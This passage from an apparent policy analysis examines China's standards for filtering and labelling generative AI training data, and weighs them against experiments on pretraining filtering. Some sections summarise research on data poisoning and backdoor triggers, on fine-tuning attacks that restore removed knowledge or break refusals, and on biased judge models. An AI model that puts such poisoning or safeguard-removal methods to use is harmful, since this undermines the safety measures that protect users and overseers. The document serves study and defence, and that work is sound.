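The threshold itself is lenient. If every source were exactly at the 5% limit, a filter that removed a fifth of the bad items and no good ones would raise the corpus's pass rate to about 96%. Reaching a true pass rate of 98% would require removing about three-fifths of the bad items. The filtered corpus in the example above has a pass rate of 99.7%, well above both thresholds.

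An overall pass rate is also a poor measure of rare content. If 100,000 documents in a corpus of a billion explained how to commit some serious crime, they would make up 0.01% of it. A sample of 4,000 would contain none of them about two times in three, and finding one would not affect the result. The check is therefore much better suited to common problems, such as pornography or insults, than to small amounts of very dangerous material.

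For the software check, the assessor checks at least 10% of the data with keywords or classification models. Sampling error is negligible at this scale, and the result depends almost entirely on the tool. If the assessor uses the same classifier that the provider filtered with, at the same settings, it will flag nothing, because the provider has already deleted everything it flags. The measured pass rate will be 100%, however many bad documents the classifier missed. A different classifier that is just as accurate but makes its mistakes on different documents will catch 2,700 of the 3,000 remaining bad documents and wrongly flag about 19,000 good ones. The measured pass rate will then be 97.7%, so a corpus that is 99.7% clean will fail.

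Appendix B does not require a separate tool, or a manual review of flagged items before the assessor calculates the rate. Both would make the 98% figure more meaningful. Without them, the manual check is the better evidence, even though its threshold is lower.

### What the Training Data Specification adds

The final Training Data Specification differs considerably from the April 2024 draft, which CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2025) translates. The final text adds the 5% limit on sources and drops the appendix that set keyword minimums as part of the draft's requirements. Those minimums remain only in the reference appendix of the Basic Requirements.

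It also specifies what the vague demand for several sources means. Each type of data needs at least two sources, and each source must supply at least 1% of that type. Code, images, audio and video are separate types, as is text in each language. Read literally, the 1% minimum limits each type to 100 sources, which would rule out an ordinary web crawl if every domain counts as a source. The State Administration for Market Regulation words the corresponding test slightly differently, as a minimum for each *kind* of source, such as websites, other organisations or users. That reading is workable and is probably what the drafters meant, but it is a weak guarantee of diversity because a provider could take 99% of its Chinese text from one kind of source and 1% from another.

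This standard makes data easier to trace because it requires each sample to have metadata on its origin: the web address for a page, the dataset and organisation for outside data, and the service name and a user identifier for users' inputs. Assessors check at least 1,000 samples for each type of source, compared with 100 in the draft. If a website later turns out to contain stolen medical records, the provider can find every page it took from there. However, the metadata also links users' inputs to a person. The standard recommends, but does not require, removing identifying details and separately storing the information needed to restore them.

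Multilingual models need a separate keyword library and classification model for each language, and providers must check that translation does not change whether a text is safe. The Basic Requirements has no equivalent rule for training data, so a provider that follows only that standard could filter Arabic or Thai text with tools made for Chinese. The Training Data Specification calls for dedicated image, audio and video filters.

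Its checks on filtering are less consistent. One repeats the 96% and 98% thresholds but takes the 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, so a provider with little audio might have only a few recordings checked. Another requires a sample of at least 1,000 filtered items to contain no illegal or unhealthy information, unless the provider has recorded the bad items and kept them out of training. A sample of 1,000 items from the corpus in the worked example would contain at least one bad item about 96% of the time. That corpus would easily pass the first check but usually fail the second, unless the provider had somehow recorded the items its filter missed.

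Fine-tuning data must meet all the rules for pre-training data and some further ones. After filtering, it must contain no known risk content. A stricter limit makes sense because each fine-tuning example influences the model's answers more than a pre-training example does. Taken literally, though, the limit would also ban the harmful questions that developers pair with refusals to teach a model when to decline, which the drafters presumably did not intend.

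Developers often fine-tune on text that another model wrote. The provider must then record which service and version produced the text and when, and must look for false statements that could mislead the new model. It should also check such data against human values and ethics. The check covers distillation data, meaning one model's outputs used to train another. Providers that revise their fine-tuning data over several rounds must record and publish its history, but the assessor only checks for the record, so a provider could pass without publishing anything.

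The specification also covers data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in the training data. The attacker may add a large amount of wrongly labelled or irrelevant data to make the model worse overall, or a smaller amount with a particular feature so that the model gives wrong answers when that feature appears in the input. Providers "should" test for both, and the matching assessment item is optional. Random sampling is poorly suited to finding the second kind because it is rare. Providers "shall" also assess whether their data are authentic, but neither the requirement nor its test explains what that involves.

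### Copyright

Under the Basic Requirements, a provider must have a policy on intellectual property in its training data, keep it up to date, and name a person in charge of it. It must not infringe other people's rights. It must also run a complaints channel and warn users in the service agreement about the legal risks of using what the model generates.

The standard bans copyright infringement, but whether training without permission counts as infringement depends on copyright law. A provider that believes the law allows it to train on published articles can therefore claim to comply without licensing them. The introduction to CSET's translation goes further than the text by describing the standard as keeping copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has explicit permission.

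Copyright infringement is one of the 29 risks, so it also counts in the 5% source test. A site full of pirated novels should therefore fail. A newspaper's own website should pass because its articles do not infringe anyone's rights, even if copying them into a training set without permission turns out to be illegal.

The assessment is mainly paperwork. The assessor reads the policy and the user agreement, interviews the person in charge, looks for the complaints channel and types some test questions into the service, but does not open the training data. The Training Data Specification adds a check of at least 1,000 items for signs that the provider identified and dealt with the main infringement risks. The 2024 draft had a more demanding check, in which 4,000 items were manually examined to see whether the provider's records of infringement risks were accurate.

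### Personal data and consent at web scale

Before using data that contain personal information, a provider must have the consent of the people concerned or another legal ground. Sensitive personal information requires separate consent or another legal ground. CSET's translation of the main clause has "and" instead of "or", which would make consent necessary in every case. The Chinese original uses *huozhe* (或者), meaning "or", and CSET's translation of the assessment method also has "or".

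DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the binding law in effect since November 2021, contains the most useful alternative ground for web data. Article 13 allows a company to handle, without consent and "within a reasonable scope", information that people have disclosed themselves or that is otherwise lawfully public. A provider can argue that this covers a professor's public web page. The argument is weaker for a patient's posts in a support forum, and it fails for a leaked customer database because nobody disclosed it lawfully.

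To apply these rules to a crawl, a provider would have to find every item about an identifiable person, decide whether it is sensitive, and establish a legal ground for using it. Software can find phone and identity card numbers reasonably well, but it is much worse at detecting a story that identifies someone through their village, job and illness. Establishing a legal ground is the hardest step, because a web page rarely shows who posted the information or whether they had the right to. Under the State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), binding since January 2025, a company that relies on consent must also get it from a parent or guardian for anyone under 14, and a crawler cannot determine the age of an anonymous poster.

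Appendix B nevertheless sets a test that allows no failures. The assessor samples at least 4,000 items from all the training data, and every item with personal information needs consent or another legal ground. If 0.1% of the items in a corpus contained personal information without either, a perfect assessor would find at least one violation 98% of the time, and the provider would fail. Very few web crawls would pass unless the assessor interpreted "reasonable scope" generously. Even finding no violations in 4,000 items would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 0.075%, which in a corpus of a billion documents could still mean 750,000 violations.

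An assessor can therefore check consent for users' inputs, where the provider should have a record for each person, and to some extent for purchased data, where there are contracts and evidence from suppliers. For scraped pages there is usually no consent to check. The realistic alternative is to judge whole categories of sources, for example by accepting company websites and excluding medical forums, and to remove identifying details before training. The Training Data Specification recommends anonymisation, although it too lists consent or another legal ground as a condition for collecting personal information. CSET doubts that the stricter parts of the Basic Requirements are enforceable, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they release models.

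Under Article 24 of the State Council's binding regulation, a company whose automated tools unavoidably collect unnecessary personal information, or personal information without the legally required consent, must delete or anonymise it. If that is technically difficult, the company may only store and protect the information. A provider that finds such data in its corpus before training must therefore leave them out. The article does not mention trained models, so it is unclear what a provider must do if it finds the data after training.

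## What experiments show about filtering training data

Source limits and pass rates are based on the assumption that a model trained on cleaner data will be safer. Researchers test this by training models from scratch, changing only the data, and comparing the models' knowledge and answers. The results support the assumption for specialised knowledge, such as how dangerous viruses work. They are mixed for insults and other toxic language, and in one experiment a model trained only on the cleanest text was easier to misuse. There is less evidence about the opinions models express, but small amounts of slanted text can shift them.

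### Hazardous knowledge

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether filtering still works as models grow. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping related subjects such as biology. They chose medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons, because models this small have too little knowledge of weapons for a test to detect any loss. One method deleted whole documents. The other worked on tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes, and cut only the medical passages out of each document.

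At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall, except that token filtering slightly reduced their performance in biology. The Chinese standards count bad items, which suggests filtering by whole document, so the document-filtering result is probably the better guide to what their filtering rules can achieve.

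O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering on larger models and on a subject closer to the real danger, biology that is useful for both medicine and weapons. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing text on this subject. Their stronger filter deleted documents that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which removed 8.4% of the main corpus. The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of this biology in which they rated each possible answer without seeing the others. Their general abilities were unaffected.

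The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of related biology papers. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models that had learned the material and were then trained to suppress it. This resistance is especially valuable for models that anyone can download, because anyone can also fine-tune them. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker could easily afford more computing power than they used, but they expect good training material to be harder to obtain.

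Rathi and Radford also found that medical knowledge was harder to restore after filtering than after a leading technique for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject. An attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering and 13 times as many after token removal.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic measured a much smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data for a model they describe only as medium-sized. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about such weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's 8.7-point advantage over guessing. General knowledge, prose and code did not get significantly worse. Because the unfiltered model was barely better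 than guessing, this is weak evidence about models with expert knowledge.

Chen and colleagues also showed that an accurate classifier does not guarantee a good filter. A large language model given written instructions performed best of the methods they compared on their test documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. But when they combined it with a smaller fine-tuned classifier to filter the real corpus, the model trained on the result showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, differed too much from real web pages. A provider that tunes its filter to reach China's 98% pass rate could make a similar mistake, because the check measures what a classifier flags without testing what a model learns from the filtered data.

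Rathi and Radford also deliberately flipped some of their classifier's decisions and found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the threshold so that the filter removed more text, but this made the models worse at other subjects.

Newer work combines filtering with other methods. In *DETER* (2026), the researchers removed medical text from ordinary training and used some of it for "suppression", extra training steps that push a model away from predicting such text. They filter as well because a larger model might have room to learn a subject despite the suppression. Their largest model had about 1 billion parameters, and they trained each model only once, so they do not claim that the trend they found holds for dangerous knowledge or much larger models.

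The leading commercial models are far larger than 6.9 billion parameters and may learn more from each document. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether such models need ever more extensive filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become more effective as models grow, but only up to a point, after which a very capable model could learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses.

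### How removed knowledge returns

Pre-training teaches a model facts, and also how to read a text and answer questions about it. Filtering removes some of the facts but leaves the reading ability intact. If a user pastes in a scientific paper, or a search tool retrieves one, the model can use information from the paper that was not in its training data.

O'Brien and colleagues tested filtered models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking each question with and without the abstract. The models did badly without the abstract but well with it. Circuit breaking, a form of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, largely prevented them from using the abstracts. However, no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

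A filtered model that can look up documents adds little when a single web page gives a clear answer, because a person who can find the page can simply read it. An AI agent probably adds more if it finds dozens of papers, works out which ones are reliable and helps a beginner apply them. A filtered model's ability to use retrieved documents can also be useful. A company that keeps control of its model could store sensitive papers in a separate database and open it only to vetted users, who would get a capable research assistant while everyone else used the filtered model without the database.

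For a public chatbot with web search, training-data filtering therefore has to be combined with controls on search results and the model's output. A pass rate for the training corpus doesn't measure the safety of those results or that output.

### Toxic language

Toxic language is different because a model needs very little specialised knowledge to produce it. A model can form an insult from ordinary words it learned from harmless text. It also needs some ability to recognise insults to avoid writing them.

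*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), an early study of this trade-off, tested one toxicity filter that kept about 91% of a large corpus. The filter reduced a combined measure of toxic output by 18%, but also made the model about 1% worse at recognising toxic text. The reduction seems worth the small loss, but the comparison doesn't account for the safety training that developers carry out after pre-training.

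Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) included that later stage in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content. The 4chan posts made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on a scale from 0 to 100.

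| Correction after pre-training | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity as the model writes. Li and colleagues argue that a model that has read more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress toxicity with less damage to the model's other abilities. In a small artificial model, they found that concepts with little training data overlapped more with unrelated ones.

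The table also shows the limits of the argument for including toxic data. Without correction, toxic data made the model worse, and with ordinary fine-tuning it improved the score by less than two points. Strong steering produced the best score but damaged general language ability more in the model trained with toxic data than in the clean one, while weak steering did little damage to either. The benefit of steering also shrank once toxic posts exceeded 10% of the data. A developer who releases a model without safety training should filter, but one who plans extensive safety training has reason to test whether some toxic text helps.

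Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that an extremely strict filter can backfire. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different selections. They taught every model to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, and measured how often attacks still got a harmful answer.

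| Pre-training data | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe pages, plus harmful pages rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus texts explaining why some conduct is harmful | 20.0% |

Adding warning tags to harmful passages, and steering the model away from text likely to need such a tag, reduced the rate to 8.4%. Before the mathematics training, nearly all attacks failed on every model, so the choice of data mainly affected how well the safety training lasted. Keeping only the safest pages also removed much useful factual text, which may explain part of the bad result. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) later found that a model using this kind of steering was safest when the added safety data appeared from the start of pre-training.

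O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile these findings with their own. A developer can remove a precise scientific fact by removing the few documents it comes from, whereas a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests can emerge from almost any text. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the available experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

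### Opinions and framings

Thousands of texts that are each accurate and polite can still spread an opinion through a consistent choice of which events to mention and whom to praise. A filter that searches for banned words or dangerous facts may find none in them.

The most relevant evidence for China comes from a 2026 *Nature* study by Waight, Yang and colleagues, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in the multilingual data that developers use for pre-training. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) recounts that further training on this material made models more favourable to the Chinese government. Neither a toxicity filter nor a weapons filter would have removed this media.

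Very small amounts of slanted text can shift a model's preferences. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens came from passages favouring one company over a competitor. The models became clearly more likely to prefer the favoured company. Later fine-tuning on neutral data weakened the preference, especially in larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the two largest kept less than 15%. Preferences between companies are probably easier to shift than political views, which appear in far more of a model's training data.

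Developers can also add text to training data to influence how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that adding artificial documents about AI systems improved the model's initial tendencies, with only a marginal effect on its general abilities. The paper notes that the method does not obviously require special filtering of the remaining data.

### Shares and absolute numbers

China sets its thresholds as percentages, allowing at most 5% bad content in a source and requiring pass rates of 96% and 98% after filtering. Whether a percentage is the right measure depends on the kind of harm.

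An experiment with image models provides the best support for using percentages. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on datasets with different shares of violent, sexual or otherwise unsafe images. Each version then generated 10,000 images, 90% of them from prompts designed to produce unsafe content.

| Unsafe images in the training data | Unsafe images generated |
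|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

To separate the effect of the share of unsafe images from the effect of their number, the researchers put the same 96,000 unsafe images into a dataset of 1 million and one of 8 million. Training on the smaller dataset, where they made up 9.6% of the images, led to 26.2% unsafe output, compared with 20.6% for the larger, where they made up 1.2%. When the researchers kept the share at 1.2%, datasets of 1 million and 8 million images gave similar results. For common kinds of unsafe content, a rule should therefore be based on their share of the dataset rather than their number.

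Reducing the unsafe share of the training data from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than one percentage point, while removing the remaining 5% lowered it by almost nine. If the same curve held for a Chinese provider, a model trained on a corpus just inside the 5% limit would be hardly safer than one trained on a corpus with twice as much unsafe content, and most of the benefit would come from filtering well beyond what the standard requires. However, only about 1% of the images from ordinary prompts were unsafe, whatever the training data, so users who were not looking for such images would notice no difference.

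Even perfect filtering would not have prevented all unsafe output. When Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6% of the model's output was still unsafe, perhaps because the model could combine harmless elements into a harmful picture. Fine-tuning on entirely safe images then raised the share of unsafe output by 8.7 percentage points in the model with the cleanest original data.

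*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of malicious documents an attacker needs to corrupt a model stays roughly constant as the model and its dataset grow. A rule that limits the share of harmful documents therefore gives less protection against such attacks as datasets get larger. For example, 1,000 malicious documents are 0.1% of a corpus of one million but only 0.0001% of a corpus of one billion. Both shares are far below China's limits, and a manual check of 4,000 documents from the larger corpus would almost never find one.

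A stricter percentage would not solve this, because no assessor could realistically examine enough documents by hand to enforce it. It makes more sense to record where data came from, limit how much untrusted sources can contribute and test the finished model for backdoors. The Chinese standards contain versions of these measures, but they are separate from the percentage rules, and a good pass rate is not evidence that they worked.

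Hazardous knowledge probably lies somewhere in between. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, learned some French from phrases scattered through English documents. Likewise, a few clear explanations of a dangerous technique might be enough for a capable model to learn it, however small their share of the corpus. For opinions, the share may matter more. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, the same share of slanted text had a roughly similar effect on models of all sizes before fine-tuning, although the largest was trained on about 20 times as much of it as the smallest. But model size and the amount of data changed together, so this is only suggestive.

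### What filtering costs

Filtering needs little computing power compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the classifier in their two-stage filter used 0.83% of the computation needed for training, because a quick keyword search first cleared more than 90% of the documents. A full run took about a day and a half on 80 specialised chips.

Losing useful text is a bigger problem. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered data for the final stage of pre-training, keywords alone removed 9.4% of the documents. Adding a classifier to review the flagged documents cut this to 5.0%, because it judged almost half of them acceptable.

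How much filtering hurts a model depends on how much data the developer can spare. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) examined filters that remove low-quality text and found that, with enough computing power and limited data, using no filter can be best. Safety filters have a different purpose, but they also reduce the amount of text available for training. Mistakes are also expensive to correct, because a developer may discover a faulty filter only at the end of a long training run and may then have to retrain the model from scratch.

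Filtering can also affect refusals. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their filtered models to decline medical questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so it would have trouble meeting the Basic Requirements, which test both refusing and answering.

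Outsiders cannot easily tell how leading companies weigh these drawbacks. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that the big laboratories were "incredibly secretive" about pre-training. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the data for an open model, but companies rarely publish how much they remove. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler practice, in which the developer removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data, and left filters for individual harms to future models.

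### How far the results apply to China's rules

None of these experiments used the 29 risks that Chinese providers filter for, and most of the data was in English. The results are more relevant to some of those risks than to others.

Slurs, obscenity and much of the discrimination on the list resemble the toxic text in the experiments by Li and by Maini. Filtering should make an uncorrected model less likely to produce such content. But Chinese providers also fine-tune their models to refuse, so they might get better results by rewriting some harmful pages to add context than by deleting them all. Deletion is a more direct way to meet the Basic Requirements, because a deleted page can't lower the pass rate, whereas a filter might still flag a rewritten one.

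Political content combines all three targets. Knowledge of a suppressed protest is factual, so the biology experiments suggest that removing every account of it would leave a model without that knowledge. This would be harder than removing virology, because references to a major political event are scattered through biographies, novels, foreign news and discussions of other subjects, often in several languages, and some mention only a date or allude to the event indirectly. A model with a search tool could also retrieve the information.

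The models in Rathi and Radford's experiment could still distinguish medical text from other text after filtering, but they were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another. Similarly, a model trained on no text about a sensitive period of history might recognise the subject as unfamiliar but be unable to tell an extreme question from an innocent one, a distinction the standard requires.

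The study of state media suggests that a model's political attitudes depend on the overall mix of sources as well as on which individual documents are removed. The vague requirement to combine foreign and domestic data could therefore influence a model's views more than the precise 5% limit does, although no published experiment has compared the two.

The results on weapons and toxicity are least useful for copyright, trade secrets and privacy, where the main concern is often that a model will reproduce a particular text or personal detail. Removing the text from the training data is an obvious remedy, and the Beam developers also removed duplicates to reduce memorisation. But a classifier trained to recognise a topic or an insulting tone is no better than a keyword list at determining who owns a text or whether someone consented to its use.

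## Labelling training data: rules, annotators and checks

Labelling determines which answers a model's training rewards. In the Labelling Specification, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) gives two possible answers to a user's question about downloading pirated software. In one, the model declines, explains that piracy breaks Chinese copyright law, and suggests buying the program or finding a free legal alternative. In the other, it points out how much money piracy saves, warns about viruses and lists download addresses. The person labelling the data, called an annotator, marks the refusal as the better answer.

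To use this item for ordinary fine-tuning, developers need only the question and the refusal, which the model learns to imitate. For preference training they need both answers, and they usually train a separate "reward model" that gives each answer a score *r*. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses a common formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the two scores into a probability that the refusal is better: *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)), where *r*₁ is the score of the refusal and *r*₂ the score of the answer with the links.

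Suppose the reward model first gives the refusal 0.5 and the links 1.5, so *p* is 27%. The training program adjusts the reward model's parameters to raise *p*, which reaches 95% once the refusal leads by three points. The reward model then scores new answers from the chatbot, and further training makes the chatbot give high-scoring kinds of answers more often. If the annotator had picked the wrong answer, the same steps would have made the chatbot more willing to help with piracy.

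A safety label can apply to a single answer rather than a pair. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, describes a safety reward model trained on 106,000 prompts, each with an answer labelled "safe" or "unsafe".

### The rules in the Basic Requirements

The piracy example is safety labelling, while writing an introduction to Beijing for a tourist is functional labelling. The rules for the two differ mainly in how much of the work a second person must check.

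| Subject | Rule | In the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Separate rules for functional and safety labelling, with aims, data formats, methods and quality indicators | Required |
| Written rules | Coverage of all 31 listed risks in the safety rules | Optional |
| Annotators | Training, an examination before they start, and periodic retraining and re-examination | Required |
| Annotators | Different people for labelling and reviewing within a task | Required |
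| Functional labels | A manual sample from every batch | Required |
| Safety labels | Approval of every item by at least one reviewer | Required |
| Storage | Separate storage for safety-labelling data | Optional |

Annotators study the relevant laws, the rules for their task, the labelling software, quality and safety checks, and data security. Only those who pass an examination may label, and the provider can later suspend them or withdraw their permission. The standard sets no pass mark or interval between examinations. A separate reviewer is useful because someone who misunderstood a rule while labelling would probably misunderstand it again while checking.

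The provider must relabel a functional batch if the sample from it contains inaccurate content, and discard the batch if the sample contains illegal or unhealthy information. The standard does not specify the size of the batch or the sample. In a batch of 10,000 items with 10 illegal ones, a random sample of 100 would include at least one illegal item only about 10% of the time, compared with about 65% for a sample of 1,000. Because finding a single illegal item means discarding the whole batch, the provider has an incentive to sample as little as possible.

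Separate storage is presumably meant to prevent leaks of, and accidental training on, safety-labelled data, which contains harmful prompts and deliberately bad answers.

The assessor reads the rules, training files, examination records and work logs, including at least 10 sets of task records to see whether different people did the labelling and the review. According to CSET's translation, the assessor checks that every safety item has a record of manual review, but does not judge whether any label is right. A provider with complete records and poor labels would pass this part of the assessment, although poor labels might lower its score in the later tests of the model's answers.

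### What the Labelling Specification adds

The Labelling Specification applies to whoever organises the labelling, whether the provider or a contractor. The organiser must regularly assess the security of its labelling platform, fix weaknesses, and log who did what and when. A labelling centre needs entry controls, and people who work elsewhere need secure devices and connections. The April 2024 draft, SAMR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), included a preference for Chinese-made platforms and a requirement that organisers look for sensitive personal information in the data and anonymise it. The final text drops both.

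The Basic Requirements calls for only two roles, but the Labelling Specification has four. Annotators label, reviewers check their work, arbitrators settle disputes, and supervisors sample everyone's work and watch for security problems. The draft barred anyone from holding more than one role in the same task. The final text bars people only from reviewing what they label, so a reviewer could also arbitrate a dispute about their own decision.

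The written rules must include examples of good and bad answers, ways to recognise a wrong label, and a plan for security incidents. Functional answers should be accurate, useful, current, logical and readable. Annotators make an error if they force an answer to a question that has none, or write in a personal style the task didn't call for.

The organiser can verify a batch by having people who did not work on it check a random sample, or by having software check the batch and people then sample the software's results. For each correction, the organiser records both versions, the people responsible and the times. If more than 5% of the safety labels fail the safety check, the organiser must discard the batch.

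The specification also recommends at least 200 safety items for each risk, or 6,200 for all 31, and that safety items make up at least 3% of all labelled data. The draft had recommended 30% of the labelled fine-tuning data. The assessor looks at the share, but the expected results contain no minimum, so an organiser with 1% can pass. The assessment method doesn't include the 200-item recommendation. For a large developer, 6,200 items is a small number, since DeepSeek's 106,000 prompts are 17 times that total.

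### Disagreement between annotators

Careful people often disagree about what is harmful. Researchers usually measure agreement between two annotators with Cohen's kappa, κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the share of items on which the annotators agree and *c* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction is important when harmful answers are rare. Two people who each mark 5% of answers as harmful at random will agree on 90.5% of all answers, so observed agreement of 95% gives a kappa of only 0.47.

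Agreement between annotators depends heavily on the subject and the task. For *SalamahBench* (2026), a set of Arabic safety prompts, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.82 to 0.89 on 500 prompts. In one task, they only had to accept or reject a category that the researchers had proposed, which is easier than choosing one. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.55 for borderline prompts drawn from a strong safety classifier's mistakes. In *DisaBench* (2026), which covers harms to disabled people, agreement on models' answers averaged 0.31, and the annotators disagreed on 27% of the answers. They agreed most about physical harm and stereotyping and least about pity. "Harming the national image" is probably at least as open to interpretation as pity.

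Annotators also differ in how strict they are. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model judged the same set of answers. One person marked 161 as harmful, the other 103, and the model 163. Such a difference could decide whether a provider keeps a batch under China's 5% rule. A provider with a batch of 2,500 safety items would have to discard it at 161 failures (6.4%) but could keep it at 103 (4.1%).

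Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, investigated why people disagree about which chatbot answers are unsafe. They used 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated, and trained a simple model on each person's ratings to learn what led that person to call an answer unsafe. They then compared these models with one trained on experts' ratings.

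Some annotators had misunderstood the task and marked a safe answer as unsafe because the user had written something harmful. Others had found that the instructions did not specify whether changing the subject was an adequate reply to a harmful remark. Judgements also differed between groups. For example, annotators with a college education objected to an answer recommending tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while those with less education accepted it. The researchers do not claim that education caused the difference.

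The Chinese standards deal reasonably well with misunderstandings through training, examinations and written examples. Arbitrators can resolve unclear cases, and their records could help the organiser improve its rules. But neither standard requires two people to label the same item independently. The reviewer normally sees the existing label and may accept it, so many disagreements will never reach an arbitrator. The standards also do not require a measure of agreement such as kappa.

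Differences in annotators' values are harder to handle. An arbitrator can settle disagreements about political content, where the regulator presumably wants one official answer. But on discrimination, a single arbitrator may overrule the people who best understand the harm. In *DisaBench*, each annotator gave the highest harm ratings to categories that matched their own experience of disability.

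Better labels improve the tools trained on them, though the one measured gain is modest. *Paved with True Intents* replaced an existing dataset's labels with its own and raised its classifier's average F1 score from 0.800 to 0.811.

### Labels produced by other models

Developers increasingly have language models do the labelling. DeepSeek created 66,000 pairs of answers for its helpfulness reward model by prompting an earlier model, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, assembled 40 million pairs. Over eight rounds, people labelled a small set, and language models labelled a larger one using similar human-labelled pairs as a guide. After each round, the researchers found the pairs that their reward model got wrong and had the language models label more pairs like those.

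This stage produced about a million pairs. Models alone then checked tens of millions more, and the researchers kept 26 million pairs in total. Their largest reward model beat every other open one on seven benchmarks, so labels that come mostly from models can be good enough to train on.

The main danger is consistent bias. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisier but less biased than labels from models. Random errors partly cancel out over many items, but if a labelling model always treats a polite evasion as safe, a model trained on its labels will learn to evade.

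Researchers have measured two such biases. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) reports that Llama models judging summaries strongly preferred those written by models to those written by people, and that fine-tuning on human text reduced this preference the most. *Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a judge model can give inflated scores to a model trained on the judge's output or on a related model's output. Judges can also disagree with each other. Oesterling and colleagues compared five language models and found that any two gave conflicting safety labels to 10–20% of the answers.

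The Basic Requirements counts automatic labelling as labelling, so the same rules apply to it. Manual review of every safety item is the best protection in the standards against a labelling model's biases. Functional labels are much less protected, because people need to check only a sample. The Labelling Specification also requires generative labelling tools to comply with the laws on generative AI. However, an organiser may still use the same model to write answers, label them and run the automatic check.

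### The cost of review

Human annotators are slower and more expensive than models, especially when answers are long. For *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators spent about 419 seconds choosing between two long answers to a hard question. Also marking the good and bad passages took only 9% longer and produced about ten training pairs instead of one.

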